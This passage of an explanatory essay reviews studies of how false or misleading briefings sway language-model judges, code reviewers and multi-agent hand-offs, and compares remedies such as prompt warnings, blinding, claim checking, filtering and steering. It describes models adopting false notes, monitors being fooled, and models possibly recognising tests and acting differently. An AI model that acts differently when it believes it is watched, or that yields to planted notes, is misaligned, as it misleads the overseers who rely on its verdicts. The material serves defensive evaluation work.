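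Using separate calls removes one clue that this is a test, because each call pairs a track with only one briefing and so doesn't reveal that only the label changes. Using the real system prompt and data format, and mixing the test tracks with routine ones, removes other clues. The experimenter can then compare the tidy version of the test with the realistic one. A much smaller effect in the tidy version would be a warning that the model may be recognizing the test, though it could also mean that the stated percentages made the problem easier.

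If the model writes out its reasoning, the experimenter can search that reasoning for words such as "test" or "simulation" and check whether the briefing had less effect in the runs where they appear. This is a rough check, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Recorded tracks of aircraft whose identity later became known would be the most realistic cases. Testers could use them to measure how a briefing changes the system's accuracy, descriptions and verdicts. But nobody knows the exact likelihood ratios for these tracks, so testers couldn't check whether the system gave a track precisely the right weight.

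## Ways to reduce the effect, and what they cost

A remedy that makes a system ignore false briefings will usually make it ignore some true ones too, because the system isn't told in advance which are true. The remedy therefore prevents some helpful flips, in addition to requiring extra computing. How much the lost flips matter depends on how often the briefings are right.

### Warning the model in the prompt

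The cheapest remedy is an extra sentence. Brown and colleagues, whose false expert notes had overturned correct verdicts by judging agents, tried four remedies on one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial, with an instruction to reach an independent conclusion
- a short guide to checking claims and requirements, based on the judge's past runs
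- a checklist that made the judge list the task's requirements and cite evidence for each
- a second call, without tools, that overturned any verdict of failure that cited no specific failure

Whether a remedy is worth using depends on the harmful flips it prevents and the helpful flips it loses:

break-even share of correct notes = harmful flips prevented ÷ (harmful flips prevented + helpful flips lost)

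The remedy lowers accuracy if the share of notes that are right is above this level. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for Sonnet, which was right in 74.7 percent of cases without a note. Like the earlier break-even figures for these judges, these results assume that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

| Remedy | Harmful flips, before and after | Helpful flips, before and after | Break-even share |
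|---|---|---|---|
| One-line warning | 18%, 5% | 30%, 12% | 68% |
| Guide from past runs | 18%, 8% | 30%, 13% | 63% |
| Evidence checklist | 18%, 16% | 30%, 19% | 35% |
| Second call | 18%, 16% | 30%, 29% | 86% |

The one-line warning prevented the most harm, but an operator with good experts would be better off without it. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time would raise Sonnet's accuracy by 5.5 points without the warning and by 2.4 with it. The second call lost almost no helpful flips but prevented very little harm. By design, it could not catch a false note of success. Its break-even figure is based on differences of one and two points, which could easily be due to chance.

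The starting rates differ from Sonnet's 11 and 33 percent in the main test, perhaps because they are averages that give each of the five sets of tasks equal weight. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning and the guide knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, and describe the improvements as an optimistic bound.

An instruction can also help on one set of cases and do little on another. In their study of false notes about code, Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim to verify. On the first set of flawed functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent. On a new set, accuracy rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could have been chance. The researchers had chosen this wording as the best of four by testing on the first set, so some of the gain there was probably luck. Another version printed the relevant line of code beside each note, but this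 made no difference, even though the line contradicted the note.

Instructions gave mixed results elsewhere too. Telling GPT-5.5 to prefer the X-ray nearly halved how often it switched when given a misleading preliminary note. But in the hand-off experiments by Gong and colleagues, an instruction to put the evidence first did not stop receivers from adopting wrong answers.

### Letting the model reason for longer

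Extended reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's tendency to keep a defeated conclusion in DERELAB, and it gave some protection against anchoring in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. It did not help the triage models use the later parts of a conversation better.

Step-by-step reasoning had an uneven effect on hand-offs. When Gong and colleagues asked four receivers to reason this way about questions from HotpotQA, none became significantly better at resisting the sender's mistakes. GPT-5.4 adopted a wrong answer in 32 percent of cases with reasoning and 15 percent without it. On a harder set of questions, Kimi K2.6 adopted the wrong answer in 10 of 18 cases with reasoning and 14 of 15 without it. Reasoning worked much better when the researchers had planted the conflict. In those tests, DeepSeek V3.2 followed the message in 9 percent of cases with reasoning and 45 percent without it.

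One possible explanation is that reasoning helps when the model has a procedure to carry out. DERELAB supplies every rule, and the invented protein worlds of Filbry and colleagues supplied every probability, so a model could work out the answer. A triage model has no rule for how many levels to change a rating when a patient has a fast pulse.

In a hand-off, the model can also reason in defense of the message. One question asked for the larger area whose most populated island is home to the Church of the Guanche People. Kimi quoted a passage that gave the right answer, Macaronesia. It then called the Canary Islands the "primary archipelagic grouping", a phrase that appears nowhere in the evidence, and gave the sender's wrong answer. Other models hardly reasoned at all. In 87 percent of the cases where GPT-5.4 gave up a right answer, its response contained no real reasoning, even though the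 prompt called for it.

Reasoning can also move the decision threshold without improving discrimination. Liu and Gao ran the same DeepSeek model with and without reasoning on code without notes. With reasoning, it flagged 78 percent of flawed functions instead of 45, but also 64 percent of patched functions instead of about 27. Discrimination (d′) hardly changed, from 0.49 to 0.41, while the threshold (c) fell from 0.37 to −0.57. An operator who counted only the flaws the model found would have mistaken the lower threshold for better judgement.

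The extra text a model writes when it reasons can take a lot of computation. In the number game that Jhaveri and colleagues used to study how models test their guesses, Qwen3-32B wrote about 7 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn without reasoning and about 1,030 with it.

### Withholding the briefing

Forensic scientists can reduce the influence of a briefing by controlling when an examiner receives it. In 2015, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking. Before seeing the suspect's print, the examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and writes down its features, with a level of confidence. After seeing the print, the examiner may revise this analysis only within limits and must record each change. In the Mayfield case, such a record would have shown a supervisor how the examiner's reading changed after he saw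 Mayfield's print.

Blinding a language model is easier than blinding a person, because software can start a new call with only the observations in its context. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports on 32 code review cases where misleading text had hidden a flaw. Removing the written description of the change restored detection in 16 of them, and also removing the commit message and code comments restored it in 12 of the other 16.

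Hiding the whole briefing can remove useful information, such as a description of what the code is supposed to do. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, by Murphy (2026), became substantially more accurate on prediction-market questions when its initial briefing included the market price.

A compromise is to show the briefing to only some of the agents. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, built such a system to find software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Each investigation starts with a ticket, which may include the reporter's theory about the cause. The system works as follows:

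1. A model rewrites the ticket as a neutral list of symptoms and stores the theory separately.
2. Conventional programs select the relevant recordings, and a model condenses them into a timeline.
3. Four analysts, each a separate model session, study the symptoms and the timeline without seeing the theory. A fifth gets the theory too, and must look for evidence for and against it.
4. The system merges matching explanations and ranks them, favouring those that several analysts reached separately.

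In 12 past incidents, the system listed a faulty file among its top three explanations 10 times. A single agent that used the same model and tools but saw the whole ticket did so 8 times. The system's median cost was $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. The difference of two incidents is small, and the system also had more analysts and a larger budget, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the theory.

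Two of the cases show why it can help to hide the reporter's theory from some analysts but not all of them. In one, a truck sometimes drove onto a forbidden ramp edge after briefly exceeding its speed limit, and the reporter blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations did the same. The real fault was that the excess speed had switched off the search for dangerous terrain. An analyst in the larger system who had not seen the reporter's theory found this fault. In the other case, only the analyst with the reporter's theory produced the explanation that both human experts considered fully correct, so discarding the theory would have lost that explanation.

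The ranking can also place a correct explanation too low. In the first case, the correct one came third because only one analyst had found it. The analysts ran on the same model and read the same timeline, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigators.

The neutral description worked because it kept the fact that the truck had exceeded its limit and removed only the theory about why. For the radar contact, the blind reader should still be told that attackers have lately flown with their radar off, because that changes what radar silence means, but not that the officer thinks this contact is hostile.

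### Keeping the first answer

In a pipeline based on sequential unmasking, the model answers from the evidence, then sees the message and gives a final answer. Gong and colleagues tried this on four sets of questions. The models receiving the messages still benefited from correct ones, but answering first did not protect their final answers from wrong ones. Liu and Gao had a similar result when a model reviewed code before seeing the analyser's notes. Accuracy rose by only 5 points when the notes gave false assurances, which could have been chance. Answering first also made true notes more useful, again by about 5 points.

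An early answer therefore does little good if the model can replace it. Suppose an agent starts from even odds, reads the climbing track alone, and reports a 20 percent chance of an attack. It is then told "hostile" by a source that is right 60 percent of the time, and reports 80 percent. The blind reading achieves nothing if the pipeline passes on only the 80 percent figure. Software that has stored both figures can calculate that this source should have raised the estimate only to 27 percent, and flag the answer.

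The software should keep the description of the track as well as the probability. If the description changes from "climbing" to "descending" after the briefing, either the briefing caused a misreading or the first reading was wrong, and someone can check the recorded altitudes. If both descriptions are "climbing" and only the verdict has changed, the question is whether the officer's word justified the change. Storing the first answer adds almost no overhead once the pipeline has made the blind call.

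### Checking each claim in a separate call

After their best instruction failed, Liu and Gao separated the checking from the review. The first call received the code and the analyser's notes and marked each note as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The second call reviewed the code with the confirmed notes and a separate list of the refuted ones.

They chose this method using one set of functions, settled on their hypothesis, and then tested the method once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed functions rose from 54 to 66 percent. The method corrected 23 verdicts and made 6 correct ones wrong, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). Accuracy with true notes did not change. For Alibaba's qwen-plus, accuracy under false assurances rose from 78 to 84 percent (p = 0.13), while accuracy on flawed functions with true notes fell by 5 points.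 Both changes could have been chance.

Telling the reviewer that a note was false worked better than silently removing it. On the set used to choose the method, accuracy under false assurances rose by 13 points when the reviewer was shown the refuted notes and by 6 when they were removed. Similarly, Gong and colleagues found that telling receivers exactly where a draft had gone wrong helped more than a general warning, while pointing to the wrong place did not help. However, their corrections came from known answers, and a real checker would sometimes be wrong.

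The method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short. It also works only on claims that the evidence can refute. For example, a call can check whether the ship's records contain the military identification code that the officer mentioned, but checking the bare word "hostile" would mean making the whole judgement again.

### Filtering messages between agents

Instead of correcting a bad message, a pipeline can remove it. Gong and colleagues measured what removal does when the draft is wrong and when it is right. From those two figures, it is possible to work out how precise an error detector has to be, where precision is the share of flagged drafts that are actually wrong:

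precision needed = loss from removing a right draft ÷ (that loss + gain from removing a wrong one)

They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a real detector. The table's loss for multi-step questions follows from the average effect they report for all drafts in that set.

| Task | Wrong drafts | Gain if a wrong draft is removed | Loss if a right draft is removed | Precision needed | Detector's precision |
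|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 61% | 10.9 points | 20.7 points | 66% | 92% |
| Multi-step questions (MuSiQue) | 44% | 6.7 points | 18.9 points | 74% | 81% |
| Multi-step questions (2Wiki) | 13% | 1.7 points | 25.4 points | 94% | 35% |

The filtering results point in the same direction as these figures. When the pipeline removed only the flagged drafts, the receiver's accuracy rose from 40.0 to 46.0 percent on database queries and from 53.9 to 55.3 percent on MuSiQue. It fell from 74.2 to 73.0 percent on 2Wiki, where the detector was far too imprecise. The changes on MuSiQue and 2Wiki are small enough to be chance.

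Filtering is hardest to justify when the sender is usually right, because if only 13 percent of drafts are wrong, even a detector that seldom raises a false alarm will flag many correct drafts. The detector also missed between 39 and 57 percent of the wrong drafts, which still reached the receiver.

Giving the flagged tasks to a different model, again without the draft, worked better. Accuracy rose to 49.3 percent on database queries and 61.4 percent on the MuSiQue questions. Much of the improvement came from using stronger models. But GPT-4.1 mini, which was about as good at database queries as the original receiver, still recovered 17.4 points on tasks with wrong drafts, compared with 10.9 points from removing the draft for the original receiver.

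### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

A program can also combine the briefing with the evidence, so that the model never has to decide how much to trust the officer. The model reads the track without the briefing and estimates how likely an attacker would be to fly it and how likely an airliner would be. The program then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with the briefing, weighted by the officer's record. This way, the briefing counts exactly once and cannot affect how the model reads the track.

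The result is only as good as the numbers used to calculate it. Murphy tried this kind of explicit updating in the forecasting agent, using likelihoods the model estimated itself. It was less accurate than a simpler method in which the model kept a written "belief state" (a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions) and revised it after every search.

Murphy tested the belief state on 400 forecasting questions, using a scale from 0 to 100 where always answering 50 percent scores 50. The belief state raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4 points, which could have been chance.

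This is compatible with the better results of Filbry and colleagues, who supplied all the probabilities. Knowing how often a real F-14 climbs along a civil air route is harder than multiplying the probabilities. Explicit calculation therefore makes most sense where an operator has measured frequencies, such as an officer's record over several hundred contacts. Where the likelihoods are guesses, the calculated figure may look more reliable than it is, but it can still help identify a verdict that moved much further than the briefing could justify.

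### Training and steering the model

Some remedies change the model's behavior without adding calls to the pipeline. Jhaveri and colleagues started with two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One told the model to pick a property of its last number triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other asked it to find two rules, one for triples that fitted and one for those that did not, so that a refuted guess about one rule gave information about the other.

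The researchers report that these prompts raised the share of games in which models found the rule from 42 to 56 percent. Their table shows that those figures are averages for only the six models that used extended reasoning. The five configurations without reasoning averaged 19 percent with the ordinary prompt, 25 percent with the opposites prompt and 13 percent with the two-rule prompt.

The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models to choose tests as if they had received the opposites prompt. They used 72,000 proposals from games played with that prompt, but left the prompt out during training. Each model came close to the success rate it had reached with the prompt. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the 32-billion-parameter model's prompted games almost tripled the smaller model's success rate. Accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems fell by at most 2 percent.

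Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. The trained models were better at working out which objects switched on a machine, though not as good as untrained models with a suitable prompt. The smaller model also improved on competition mathematics. With up to five further attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60 percent of the problems in one set instead of 33 percent. But neither test measured how the models read ambiguous evidence, and in the mathematics test the researchers told the model when its answer was wrong, whereas a model given a false briefing gets no such warning.

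Training against one kind of influence can increase another. When Atwell and colleagues trained a small Llama to be more consistent, it stopped giving much extra weight to the user's opinion but moved further towards a third party's opinion. A trained model therefore needs testing with briefings from sources not used in its training.

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, changed the model's internal calculations instead. Their method has four steps:

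1. Give the model pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer they favour, and average the difference between the hidden states they produce in a middle layer. This gives a direction, v.
2. Create seven versions of the model by adding αv to the hidden state as it writes, with α running from −3 to 3.
3. Weight the versions according to how closely the current prompt's hidden state lines up with v.
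4. Combine their probabilities for the next word, using those weights.

One study tested three small open models on questions in one neutral and two slanted forms. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral's accuracy with the negatively slanted form rose from 52 to 79 percent. The share of questions it answered correctly in all three forms rose from 30 to 59 percent.

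Accuracy on neutral questions also rose, from 64 to 74 percent, so some of the gain did not come from reducing bias. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the method made Llama more accurate on each of the three forms of the questions. But the share of questions it answered correctly in all three forms fell from 59 to 50 percent, which means its answers depended more on wording. The method also requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell closed models do not normally provide. The slanted questions contained no separate observations, such as a radar track, so the method's effect on misreading is unknown.

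### A pipeline for the hostile contact

These remedies can be combined for the radar contact. Suppose the officer is right 60 percent of the time and attackers and airliners are equally common. The pipeline could run as follows:

1. Software separates the officer's verdict from any facts in his message and logs it with his name and record. If another report repeats the verdict, the software checks whether its author had a separate source.
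2. One model reads the track and the relevant facts without the verdict. It describes the flight and estimates that 10 percent of attackers and 40 percent of airliners would fly this way. Ordinary code compares the description with the recorded altitudes.
3. A separate call checks each factual claim. If the officer reports a military identification code, the call looks up the code that the ship recorded and makes sure that the track number still belongs to this aircraft.
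4. Code combines these figures with the officer's record, which gives a 27 percent chance of an attack.
5. A second model, preferably a different one, reads everything and gives its own verdict. It may argue that the briefing changes the meaning of an observation, but it has to name the fact responsible and cannot alter the log.
6. Software compares the two readings and the calculated probability, and alerts a person if they conflict.

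This takes at least three model calls instead of one and would be too slow unless some ran at the same time. The evidence for the steps comes from separate experiments, mostly on code and written questions, so a navy would have to test the whole pipeline before relying on it.

If the two models' descriptions of the same climb differ, the software should always raise an alert, because at least one description is wrong. The case for an alert is less clear when the track conflicts with the officer's view. With the flight patterns used to test this contact, the two would conflict for 22 percent of contacts, and the track would be right in 73 percent of those cases. Sending all of those cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than 73 percent of them. If the officer were right 90 percent of the time overall, conflicts would occur for 13 percent of contacts, and the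 officer would be right in 69 percent of those.

Looking only for disagreement would miss the cases that depend most on the briefing. Half of all contacts fly level towards the ship, which either kind of aircraft is equally likely to do. The blind reading then does not contradict the officer, so the system reports his verdict, which is wrong 40 percent of the time. The pipeline should label such a result as based only on the briefing and look for another observation, such as a match with a scheduled flight, before anyone acts on it.

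### The person who decides

A human reviewer may also be biased. Liu and Gao summarise decades of research on automation, which found that people follow incorrect advice from machines and overlook problems that the machines did not flag. Explanations can make people rely on the advice even more, although they help when they make the advice easy to check. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

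The West Point cadets' willingness to switch depended on how the instructions described the source. A naval officer could also count the same evidence twice, as Agarwal and colleagues found radiologists did. He might look at the climb and then treat the system's 27 percent, which is already based partly on the climb, as a second reason to call the contact civilian.

The person should therefore go through the case in the same order as the pipeline. The screen would first show the track and its recorded altitudes, and the person would enter a reading. The screen would then show the blind description, the officer's briefing with his record, and the calculated probability, with a note of what that figure already includes. If there is no time for this, the display should at least show the recorded altitude next to the label, which the captain's large display on the *Vincennes* could not do.

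It may also matter who is on duty. Seegers and colleagues asked two engineers, both familiar with the trucks' software, to judge the system's explanations against the known repair. One accepted an explanation in nine of the 12 incidents and the other in only four. They gave the same score to 31 percent of the explanations. These engineers already knew the right answer, but a reviewer of a radar contact would not. An operator that sends difficult cases to people should measure how often each reviewer is right, as it would for the officer who writes the briefing.
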